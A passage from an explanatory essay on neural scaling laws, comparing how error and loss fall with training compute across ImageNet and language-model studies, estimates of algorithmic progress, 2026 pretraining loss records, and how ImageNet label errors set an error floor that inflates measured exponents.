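The floor explains most of the difference from the earlier CLIP result. At an error of 22%, about half of CLIP's error is excess over the floor, so the slope of the total error is about 0.11, close to the 0.12 from the straight line. But the straight-line fit, with a p of 8, implies that halving the error to 11% would take roughly 300 times the compute, while the fit with a floor of 11.1% implies that no amount of compute would be enough.

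To choose between the formulas, Nezhurina and colleagues fitted both to all but the runs with the most compute, then checked their predictions for those runs. The formula with a floor was more accurate for both kinds of model. For the largest MaMMUT model, it predicted an accuracy of 80.1% and the formula without a floor predicted 82.4%, while the measured accuracy was 79.4%.

The exponent also depends on how the models train. Most runs used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, gradually shrinks. In a cheaper version of the study, the learning rate stayed constant:

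| Model | Schedule | β | Floor | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | cosine | 0.227 | 11.1% | 4.4 |
| CLIP | constant | 0.168 | 12.1% | 6.0 |
| MaMMUT | cosine | 0.233 | 7.6% | 4.3 |
| MaMMUT | constant | 0.379 | 19.8% | 2.6 |

The p of 2.6 for MaMMUT is not evidence against the limit of 4, because it relies on an error floor of 19.8%. A MaMMUT model trained with the cosine schedule reached an error of 19.7%, so 19.8% is not the lowest error possible on the task. Raising the floor in a fit can also raise β, and Nezhurina and colleagues warn that the exponents alone do not show which model improves faster.

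Another CLIP study suggests that the training method can change the slope. *Model Steering* (2025) used an existing model to guide the training of new ones. Using the formula without a floor, it reports a steeper line on ImageNet for these models than for standard CLIP.

### Language models

Kaplan and colleagues fitted the total loss with no floor, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They derived the exponent for compute, β, from the exponents for model size, batch size (the number of examples in each training step) and number of steps. As in the formula p = 1/a + 1/b, p is the sum of the reciprocals of these exponents. This gives a β of 0.054 and a p of about 18.5, and a direct fit to the best runs gave almost the same β.

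They also found that their formulas would eventually contradict each other. The most efficient way to use compute was to put most of it into larger models, so the amount of data grew slowly. Far beyond the sizes they tested, the formulas would predict a lower loss than that amount of data allowed.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind came to a different result in 2022, in the study that produced Chinchilla. They fitted the loss with a floor and separate terms for model size and data:

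L = E0 + A/N^b + B/n^a

Besiroglu and colleagues, of the research group Epoch AI, re-analysed the data in 2024 and reported minor errors in the original fit. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, list both sets of constants. Putting the exponents into ab/(a + b) gives β:

| Fit | Data exponent a | Size exponent b | Floor (nats) | β | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
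| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.285 | 0.339 | 1.69 | 0.155 | 6.5 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | 0.348 | 1.82 | 0.178 | 5.6 |

Both values of β are below 1/4, so compute grows faster than the inverse fourth power of the excess loss. Excess cross-entropy behaves like MSE, so the RMSE limit corresponds to β = 1/2 here, which is even further above the measured values than 1/4 is.

The two fits used the same data, but their floors differ by 0.12 nats. This difference is small relative to the total loss but large relative to the excess loss above the floor. For Chinchilla, the excess loss is 0.23 nats with the original constants and 0.16 with the revised ones.

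The revised constants also show why fitting the total loss gives such a small exponent. The table below assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The excess loss falls with a β of about 0.18 throughout.

| Parameters | Compute (operations) | Excess loss | Total loss | Slope of total loss | p implied by that slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.62 | 3.44 | 0.084 | 12 |
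| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.71 | 2.53 | 0.050 | 20 |
| 70 billion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.16 | 1.97 | 0.014 | 70 |

At a billion parameters, the slope is close to the 0.054 that Kaplan and colleagues measured on models of up to about that size. The losses in the two studies are therefore largely consistent in this range, but the studies describe them differently and so make different predictions for larger scales. If the slope stayed at 0.054, compute could keep reducing the loss towards zero, whereas with a floor the total loss would barely change after Chinchilla.

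Pearce and Song attribute the difference in exponents to the missing floor, the smaller models and the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, which left out the embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers). Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but about half of the total in a model with 10 million other parameters. Leaving them out also explains most of the disagreement about how to divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.5. Pearce and Song trained five tiny models and measured an exponent of 0.49 when they counted the embeddings and 0.74 when they did not.

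Recent studies often subtract a floor from the loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) does this separately for each family of models, using only the runs with the best split of compute. One power law may still not be enough. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) trained models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters and fitted their loss with a floor and two power laws. With two power laws, the slope changes with scale even after the floor is subtracted, which is why the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating any fitted scaling law as a local description.

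The results so far are as follows:

| Study | Measure of error | Floor subtracted | β | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | ImageNet top-1 error | no | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| Zhai and colleagues, average of four models | ImageNet error, ten images per class | no | 0.13 | 7.6 |
| Cherti and colleagues | ImageNet zero-shot error | no | about 0.12 | about 8 |
| Nezhurina and colleagues, cosine schedule | ImageNet zero-shot error | yes | 0.23 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
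| Kaplan and colleagues | language-model loss | no | 0.054 | 18.5 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | language-model loss | yes | 0.155 | 6.5 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | language-model loss | yes | 0.178 | 5.6 |

### Scaling up and scaling down

In July 2020, soon after the first version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* appeared, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objected that it ignored the literature of precise experiments on scaling fixed architectures and instead used scattered data points from unrelated papers. Several of those experiments, including the work of Hestness and Kaplan, were already public.

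Thompson and colleagues responded in their 2022 revision with a section comparing their method with these experiments. They argue that an experiment on one family of models cannot capture innovation by other researchers. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, studied only language models trained with one optimiser, Adam. The pooled regression covers many designs, so it follows the progress of the whole field.

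They also distinguish scaling up, which uses more compute to improve on the best existing result, from scaling down, which shrinks a good model to see how much worse it gets. When scaling down, a steep line may only show that the small versions are bad. In their extreme example, a state-of-the-art model becomes useless if its training is one operation shorter. Its error would change enormously with compute, so it would seem to scale very well. They compare this to a parallel program that "scales well" to 128 processors but is slower than an ordinary program on one processor.

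Thompson and colleagues' main example is NASNet, a family of image classifiers with a p of 5.3, far better than the field. If that trend continued, a NASNet with as much compute as XCiT-L24, one of the largest vision models, would have an error of 6.85%, compared with the record at the time of 9%. No NASNet has come close to this, so they conclude that the family probably does not scale up this well. The error of ResNets also fell faster with compute than the field's, but they were not competitive with the best models.

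EfficientNet, a family of networks that increases depth, width and image resolution together, had the best or nearly the best results at most levels of compute. Its p was 12.3, compared with 12.2 for the field. Thompson and colleagues take this as a sign that EfficientNet already includes many of the field's important innovations.

Like the 2020 regression, these comparisons count only the operations in one pass, because the papers did not report enough to work out the compute for a whole training run. A p of 5.3 per pass therefore cannot be compared with the limit of 4, since training on more data would add to it. Hestness and colleagues measured a data exponent of 0.309 for ResNets, which would add 1/0.309, or about 3.2, and bring the total to about 8.5.

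Limited data is another possible explanation for the failed NASNet extrapolation. The NASNet experiments, like those for ResNet and EfficientNet, compared networks of different sizes on the same 1.2 million ImageNet images. Under the two-term formula, a larger network cannot remove the error that comes from limited data, so the line must flatten even if the small versions are excellent. An error floor would flatten it further. The failed extrapolation is good evidence against extending a line when only network size grows, but weak evidence about experiments in which data and size grow together.

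Scaling down can mislead if researchers tune a design for its largest size and then shrink it, because the small versions perform poorly and make the line steeper. Nezhurina and colleagues reduced this risk by tuning each run and fitting only the best ones. Zhai and colleagues scaled their models both up and down. Their largest model, fine-tuned on ImageNet, set a new record with an error of 9.55%, and the line began to bend at this end of the range.

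The most direct test is to predict a larger model's performance before its results are known. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that used the same methods but up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after the main run began, it used this fit to predict the final loss very accurately. This is the kind of scaling up that Thompson and colleagues ask for, although the test measured loss on text rather than error rate on a benchmark.

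Predictions for image-text models have been less exact. Nezhurina and colleagues predicted an accuracy of 82.0% for a MaMMUT model trained on 12.8 billion pairs and measured 80.3%. They attribute the shortfall to the model seeing each pair about nine times. For a CLIP model of the same size, they predicted 79.6%, and another group had measured 79.2%.

Branwen's objection therefore holds for measuring β. Only a controlled experiment can separate the effect of compute from changes in method, and only a grid of model sizes and datasets can show whether model size and data are in balance. The pooled p of 12 combines many methods, leaves out the error floor and includes networks that grew while their data did not, so it does not mean that any particular method's compute must grow as the twelfth power of performance.

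Thompson and colleagues are right that a single model family cannot represent the field. Their regression describes how much compute published models used as the record improved, which no controlled experiment measures. They expected the field to improve faster with compute than any one family, because it also benefits from new ideas. They found the opposite, which they attribute to the flaws of scaling down, but the missing floor and the fixed dataset could also produce that result.

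In language modelling, the two approaches agree more closely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which pools published models, finds that the loss falls roughly as C^(−1/20), almost the same exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found. Adding a floor hardly changes the exponent in the pooled fit but changes it greatly in the controlled experiments. Scattered results from different groups may contain too little information to locate the floor.

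## Better algorithms and data: lower error at the same compute

The pooled ImageNet papers and the language-model records both include years in which training methods and datasets improved. A better method may reach every error rate with, say, a quarter of the compute, which shifts the line on a log-log plot sideways without changing its slope. Or it may make the line steeper, so that the reduction in compute grows as error falls. Only a steeper line changes β and the power p, which the fourth-power argument limits.

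Take an old method that has 40% error with one unit of compute and a p of 4. One rival needs a quarter of the compute throughout, and another starts level with the old method but has a p of 3:

| Target error | Old method | Quarter of the compute | Steeper line (p = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 20% | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 10% | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| 5% | 4,096 | 1,024 | 512 |

The two new methods show no difference at 10% error, so telling them apart requires measurements at several error rates.

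The usual way to write a shift is to multiply compute by an efficiency factor, A:

E = E0 + k·(A·C)^(−β)

Doubling A lowers the error as much as doubling C, and the product A·C is called effective compute. Most published estimates of algorithmic progress are estimates of how fast A grows.

### Compute needed to match an older model

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the operations needed to train later networks to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, where the right label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of pictures. Matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. For the accuracy of ResNet-50, a much better network, it halved about every 17 months. If newer methods had made the line of error against compute steeper, the savings should have been larger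 at the harder target, so the similar rates suggest that the line shifted without changing slope. The evidence is rough because the two rates cover different years.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a scaling law to published ImageNet models and separated the contributions of compute, data and algorithms. They found that new methods mostly had the same effect as more compute, halving the compute needed for a given error every nine months. The 95% interval for this halving time is 4 to 25 months, equivalent to a gain of between 8 and 1.4 times a year. The time trend in the ImageNet regression, 2.2 times a year, falls within that range.

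Estimates for language models are mostly higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months, along with estimates of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about threefold a year from Gundlach and colleagues. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate about sixfold a year. They placed models and benchmarks on a common scale, which let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark.

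The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. For each level, it fits a line through only the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model.

| Estimate | What the models had to match | Fall in compute per year |
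|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet error | 2.5 times |
| Epoch AI | language-model performance | 2.8 times |
| Ho and colleagues | combined benchmark scale | about 6 times |
| MIRI | combined benchmark index | 16 to 60 times |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Those based on benchmark scores include gains from training after the pretraining stage, which those based on a fixed pretraining loss leave out. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" because better data contributes as well as better algorithms. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more.

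None of these figures is an exponent, but steady improvement in methods can be mistaken for one. Suppose that developers use four times as much compute each year while methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. Plotting each year's best model against its actual compute would attribute the whole gain to the fourfold increase, so p would appear to be 3.1 even though it was 5.6 for every individual method. This is why adding the year to the ImageNet regression raised p from 12.1 to 15.5.

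### Data against model recipes

The efficiency factor A covers both the training recipe and the training data. To separate them, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) takes one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trains small language models with different combinations of the two. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in architecture, optimiser and training settings. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole web and filters them with a trained classifier.

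Patel and Han compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. This measure is noisier than cross-entropy, but cross-entropy on any one fixed text is not comparable between models trained on different text. At 10^19 operations, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute. Adding the separate effects of data and recipe explained 88% of the variance in the scores, so the two gains hardly interacted. If they multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9 times a year.

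That is slower than the other language-model estimates, perhaps because the experiment was so small. A run of 10^19 operations is about 60,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on bad text. They also argue that model improvements have mattered mainly by making large runs possible, since training tends to become unstable or run out of memory as networks and computer clusters grow. Such improvements let developers follow the same line further, without shifting or tilting it.

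### Choosing which examples to train on

Data selection is one of the few ideas with a theoretical case for a steeper line. Most training examples add little to what a model has already learned from others. In the earlier example of numbers labelled "high" or "low" around an unknown threshold, only the closest number on each side of the threshold affects the learner's guess. A learner with a million examples could discard all but those two and do equally well.

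*Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analyses how the choice of training examples affects the error of a perceptron, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary in many dimensions. With randomly chosen, correctly labelled examples, error falls in inverse proportion to their number. If the learner instead ranks the examples by distance from the true boundary and keeps the right ones, error can fall exponentially with the number kept. The best examples to keep are the hard ones near the boundary when data is plentiful and the easy ones far from it when data is scarce, because a learner with only a rough estimate of the boundary gains more from clear examples.

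This result requires an accurate ranking of the examples. When Sorscher and colleagues ranked them with an approximate boundary, error fell exponentially at first and then went back to a power law.

Sorscher and colleagues found that error fell faster than a power law when they discarded the right amounts of data, in experiments with ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of photographed house numbers and ImageNet. The gain on ImageNet was much smaller than the theory predicted. Most of the ten methods they compared for ranking images did poorly there, and the best needed a lot of compute and a label for every image. They then devised a ranking method that needs less compute, which groups similar images together and scores each by its distance from the centre of its group. This let them discard about 20% of ImageNet without losing accuracy. Training for the same number of epochs then takes a fifth less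 compute, an efficiency factor of 1.25.

Whether selection can change the power relating compute to error also depends on whether the compute used for selection counts. A learner that uses the full collection to decide which examples to keep cannot be more accurate than one that makes ideal use of the whole collection. So for error to fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, the collection must grow exponentially, and all of it must be read and ranked. In the threshold example, finding the two useful numbers among a million means looking at all million.

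Ranking examples can reduce total compute because it takes much less compute than training on them. A prediction takes about a third of the operations of a full training step, so scoring an image once takes about 1/300 as many operations as training on it for 100 epochs with a network of the same size. This saving is large, but it is a constant factor. The exponent improves only if a small scoring model can keep ranking examples accurately as the trained network grows, and an imperfect ranking brings the power law back as that happens.

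Selecting examples also doesn't help with noise that affects all examples equally. Someone averaging readings from an imprecise scale gains nothing by choosing among them, so the 1/√n limit still applies.

Patel and Han point out that strict filtering can hurt at larger scale, because the developer has to train on the remaining text dozens of times, which gives worse results than using a larger collection of lower average quality. Large language models are also trained on far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio suggests, up to 100 times more by their account, which makes the shortage of filtered text worse.

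### Networks that learn their own features

The other theoretical route to a steeper line starts from the linear models described earlier, whose patterns stay fixed during training. Ordinary neural networks change their internal features as they learn, and Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) extended their dynamical model to allow for this in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*.

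As before, the k-th pattern has strength k^(−λ) and accounts for a share k^(−τ) of the target. Let r = (τ−1)/λ, the power at which loss falls with training time when the features are fixed. A task is hard, in their terms, if r is below 1. Too much of the target then lies in weak patterns, and the initial features could represent it exactly only with infinitely large weights. For hard tasks, feature learning changes the time exponent from r to

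2r/(1+r)

Feature learning nearly doubles the exponent when r is small. This happens because a network working on a hard task keeps strengthening the features it needs, so it learns later patterns in fewer steps than their initial strength would suggest. For easier tasks, with r above 1, the exponent does not change and feature learning gives at most a constant-factor gain.

The image classifier that separates animate from inanimate objects, with λ of about 2.0 and τ of about 1.15, shows the size of the effect. Its r is 0.075. With fixed features, gradient descent reaches the thousandth pattern after about a million steps, and with feature learning the same formula gives about 1,700. The exponent for model size stays at 0.15, so adding the reciprocals of the two exponents gives

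- p = 1/0.075 + 1/0.15 = 20 with fixed features
- p = 1/0.14 + 1/0.15 ≈ 14 with feature learning

Both values are for MSE, where the equivalent of the fourth-power limit is 2, so even the steeper line is far from it. Other tasks come closer, and with λ = 2 and r = 0.7, p falls from 2.14 to 1.93, below the limit. However, this model has noise-free labels and uses fresh examples at each training step.

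Bordelon and colleagues confirmed the pattern in small fully connected networks that learned artificial functions on a circle and in convolutional networks on image tasks. These experiments are much smaller than commercial training runs, and it is not known whether the exponent changes in the same way at that size. Almost all networks in use already learn features, so feature learning is not a new source of progress, and the measured exponents for ResNets, vision transformers and language models already include any effect it has.

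### Savings that grow with compute

Some practical methods have an effect between shifting the error-compute line and making it steeper. Their advantage is small at low compute and grows with the size of the run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the invented example of a mixture-of-experts design that is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25.

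If the advantage grew as a power of compute between those two points, it would grow as C^0.11. That would raise β by 11% and lower a language model's p from 5.6 to about 5.0. A method that quadruples efficiency at the frontier would therefore change the exponent only slightly. If the advantage levelled off beyond 10^25, the exponent would return to its old value.

Davidson also describes how a developer could measure such an effect. The usual calculation estimates how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match the new model's performance, and compares that with the compute actually used. In an example with made-up numbers, the old methods would have needed 10^26 operations and the new model used 3 × 10^25, a gain of about 3.3. If the developer then retrains the new method with last year's 10^25 operations, the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a gain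 of only 2.5. The difference between the two gains shows how much steeper the new line is. Davidson asks AI companies to publish such data, because a forecast of progress at constant compute should use the smaller number.

### The 2026 loss records

The largest models would be the best place to look for a change in slope, and in November 2026 OpenAI released the first long record of their pretraining loss. Pachocki gave the log-perplexity of 13 base models from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines to the trend, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. They put the break in February 2026, after which the loss fell about seven times as fast. According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR has since widened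 the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

The break is large partly because loss had barely changed before it. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026). Progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before they answer.

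A simple formula shows what could have caused the change. With a fixed floor, the excess loss shrinks each year at a rate of

β × (growth of compute + growth of efficiency)

where both growth rates are logarithmic. Suppose that OpenAI's effective compute grew by a factor of 1.5 a year before 2026. If β stayed the same, a rate seven times as fast means growth of about 17 times a year. The range of four to ten gives 5 to 58 times.

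One explanation is that OpenAI found better methods faster, perhaps because AI now does part of the research. Pachocki thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, proposes something less dramatic. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the problems were solved, the company could also train larger models on computers it already had. Two years of progress at threefold a year would be a ninefold gain, and a run twice as large would make it 18-fold, about what the formula requires for one year at the new rate. gw does not claim to have proved this but considers it the hypothesis that others need to beat.

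If a backlog of research explains the faster fall in loss, the fall should slow again once the backlog runs out, whereas faster research would keep the new rate going. Nine months of data are too few to tell these explanations apart. Larger runs alone are a weaker explanation, because under a standard scaling law with a floor, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before.

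Measurement problems may also explain some of it. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model has an 11% higher loss per token, which could hide real progress before 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

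### Anthropic's curve and the capability scores

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December 2026. It runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which has a much lower loss (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had not stalled beforehand.

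Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outside estimates have usually been too high. Loss can evidently fall a long way without a matching increase in compute, which is what a series of shifts in the scaling curve would produce, even with no change in its slope.

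Kaplan also warns that developers can change the loss by altering the training or the test format. Loss also does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from feedback on their answers. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on the post, GPT-4o and o3 had losses of about 0.904 and 0.902 but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, about 0.876, and scored 137.

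In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers tried to explain why the loss has a break in early 2026 and two such capability indices do not. According to Techkoll, they suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example by reasoning longer. Benchmark scores can then rise while the loss hardly changes, and the balance between lower loss and better use of tokens has varied over time in OpenAI's models. METR labels the note as less reviewed than its reports, and the explanation is still a hypothesis.

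### Loss against time

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the OpenAI chart with training operations on the horizontal axis. Without them, the chart contains no scaling exponent. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 illustrate the problem. The loss fell from 0.904 to 0.876, but the cost power depends on how much more compute GPT-4.5 used and on the error floor of the test set. Assuming a few values for each gives:

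| Compute of GPT-4.5 relative to GPT-4o | p with no floor | p with a floor of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 35 | 11 |
| 10 times | 73 | 24 |
| 30 times | 108 | 35 |

The same two measurements are compatible with any of these. The calculation also attributes every improvement in method between the two models to compute. If a company trained two successive models with equal compute and the newer one had a lower loss, the calculation would give a p of zero.

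The break of February 2026 cannot contradict a bound on β for the same reason. A sevenfold faster fall could come from more compute, a higher efficiency factor or a steeper line, and the record's one number per model isn't enough to separate them. Even a p well below 4 between two such models could come entirely from a shift of the line, which is consistent with the fourth-power argument at any time. Kaplan's ceiling of 10^26 operations isn't enough to find the slope either, because that requires the ratio of compute between one model and the next.

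## What makes a comparison with the bound fair

The fourth-power argument gives a lower bound on p, so only a measured value below 4 could contradict it. The ninth and twelfth powers that Thompson and colleagues measured on ImageNet are therefore consistent with the bound but do not test it.

Other limits work the same way. Nobody can run a marathon in under an hour, and amateurs who finish in four hours provide no evidence about that limit. Their times also do not show that they could run three hours faster, since the world's best runners need about two hours.

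Only a sound measurement below 4 would count against the argument. The values of 3.2 and 2.6 from experiments on single methods do not count, because the first is for top-5 error, which is not an RMSE, and the second depends on an implausibly high error floor. The ImageNet regressions have similar problems with the error measure and the floor, as well as problems with their data and statistics.

### Room for improvement or a loose bound

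Thompson and colleagues conclude from the gap between theory and practice that large improvements might be possible. In 2020 they called the fourth power a sign of promise and added that algorithms in other fields have improved rapidly. To infer room for improvement from the gap, they must also assume that some method can come close to the fourth power on the task in question.

Computer scientists call a lower bound tight if a known method reaches it. For example, any program that sorts n items by comparing them needs at least on the order of n·log n comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort reaches this bound, so a program that needs many more comparisons has room to improve.

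If a bound is loose, no method can close the whole gap. For example, sorting a million items takes at least half a million comparisons, because each item must be in at least one. Merge sort needs about 19 million in the worst case, but no method based on comparisons can guarantee fewer than about 18.5 million. Almost all of the gap between merge sort and the half-million bound therefore exists because the bound is loose.

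Nobody has shown that any method can reach a p of 4 on photographs, and learning theory includes problems on which no method can. For a twice-differentiable function of ten inputs with noisy labels, p for RMSE is 12 even with the best choice of model size. If recognising ImageNet pictures were as hard as that, a measured p of 12 would already be the best possible. The 2022 revision compares the data with "(known) lower bounds", and "known" allows for this possibility.

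Past improvements do not settle the matter. Better methods have greatly reduced the compute needed for a given error, but the evidence suggests that they mostly shifted the line without making it steeper. The slope matters because going from 9% to 5% error takes about 1,200 times the compute at p = 12.1 and about 10 times at p = 4.

### Top-1 error is not an RMSE

The fourth-power bound applies to RMSE, but the ImageNet data are top-1 error rates. Thompson and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the two measures are not always equivalent. They defended the comparison because both "involve averaging error loss over query data points", meaning the test images.

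Averaging over more test images lets researchers measure a finished model's error more precisely. With 50,000 validation images and a 9% error rate, the standard error is about 0.13 percentage points. Averaging doesn't change how fast the error falls as developers add training examples, which is what the argument is about.

The defence also does not quite apply to RMSE, which is the square root of an average. Even two averages over the same images can fall at different rates, as top-1 and top-5 error did in Hestness and colleagues' ResNet experiments.

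The footnote in the 2020 version relates top-1 error to MSE, which would make the limit for top-1 error the second power instead of the fourth. The measured twelfth power is above both, so the ImageNet data are consistent with the argument either way, but the gap is larger if top-1 error behaves like MSE. The twelfth power of top-1 performance then corresponds to the 24th power of 1/RMSE, which is much further from the limit of 4 than 12 is.

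The choice of limit would matter most if the measured p were low. A p of 3 for top-1 error would contradict a limit of 4 but not a limit of 2, so researchers need to settle which limit applies before they measure p.

### How a floor inflates p

An error floor makes compute look less effective than it is. Suppose that a classifier's error is

5% + 33%·C^(−1/4)

Here the excess error has a p of exactly 4, and wrong labels account for the other 5%. The next table shows what someone would find by measuring only the total error. The fourth column compares each row with the first, and the last column gives the local slope of the curve.

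| Compute | Total error | Excess error | Apparent p since the start | Apparent p at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 33% | – | 4.6 |
| 100 | 15.4% | 10.4% | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 8.3% | 3.3% | 6 | 10 |
| 1 million | 6.0% | 1.0% | 7.5 | 23 |

A 10,000-fold rise in compute cuts the error from 38% to 8.3%, which looks like a p of 6 over the whole range and a p of 10 at the high-compute end. Fitting only the strongest models would therefore give a much worse exponent than including the weak ones, even though the method is the same throughout.

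### How many ImageNet labels are wrong

Several groups have checked the labels of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which most researchers use as a test set. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a trained network to flag 5,440 images whose labels looked doubtful, and showed each to five crowd workers. For 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the validation set, fewer than three of the five confirmed the recorded label. This is a minimum, because the workers did not check the other images.

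*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) collected the labels that a varied set of models proposed for each image. When the models disagreed with the recorded label, five people judged up to eight proposals side by side. An image could keep several labels or none. Of the images that kept at least one, 90.0% kept the recorded label.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators drew a box around each prominent object in every image. The researchers found that about 12% of the recorded labels are wrong, that a third of the images show objects from more than one class, and that 3.8% show nothing from the 1,000 classes.

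*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the two full relabellings and finds that they disagree on 14% of images. By Guo's count, 11.1% of the recorded labels are wrong according to Volkov and colleagues' annotations, and 15.7% according to Beyer and colleagues'. Part of the disagreement comes from near-duplicate classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

### Why the floor is not the label-error rate

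If 12% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that always named the right object would have an error of about 12%. CoCa's error is 9.0%, so the best models match some of the wrong labels.

They can do this because the mistakes follow patterns. The makers of ImageNet searched the web for each class and asked people whether the class appeared in each picture, so a photograph of a desk with a computer on it was labeled with whichever class had been searched for. Most ImageNet pictures of desktop computers also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the correct labels would match the recorded label for 29.9% of these pictures. Noisy Student matched it for 71.1%, so it had learned which of the correct labels the dataset tends to record.

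The same happens when labels are wrong. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduce systematic label errors more often than smaller ones. On the mislabelled images, larger networks score higher than smaller ones against the recorded labels but lower against the corrected labels.

EVA-02, the strongest model Volkov and colleagues tested, has almost the same accuracy on the original labels (91.33%) as on the new ones (91.38%). In their breakdown by type of image, 4,150 images show an ImageNet object but have the wrong original label. EVA-02's score on the original labels is too high to come from the correctly labelled images alone, so it must have given the wrong original label on at least a third of those 4,150.

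The floor for top-1 error on the recorded labels therefore consists of the labelling choices that no model can predict, and it is lower than the share of wrong labels. Nobody has measured it directly. Guo provides a rough indication from 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, which all fail on the same 1,892 images, or 3.8% of the set. Among those with a clear annotation:

- 61% have a wrong label.
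- 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects.
- 11% have a correct label and show one kind of object, which none of the 66 classifiers recognised.

On new crops of these images, the classifiers gave the recorded label only 0.7% of the time. Still, 3.8% could be too high an estimate of the floor, because a better model might get some of these images right. It could also be too low, because no single model can be right on every image that at least one of the 66 classified correctly. Some of those successes were lucky guesses between two reasonable labels.

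### What a floor does to the ImageNet exponent

The 2022 regression line shows how much difference a floor could make. On that line, error falls from 23.5% at AlexNet's compute to 9% at about 100,000 times as much. Subtracting a floor from both of these errors gives p for the excess error:

| Assumed floor | p for the excess error |
|---|---|
| none | 12.1 |
| 3.8% | 8.7 |
| 5.8% | 6.8 |
| 7% | 5.5 |
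| 8% | 4.2 |

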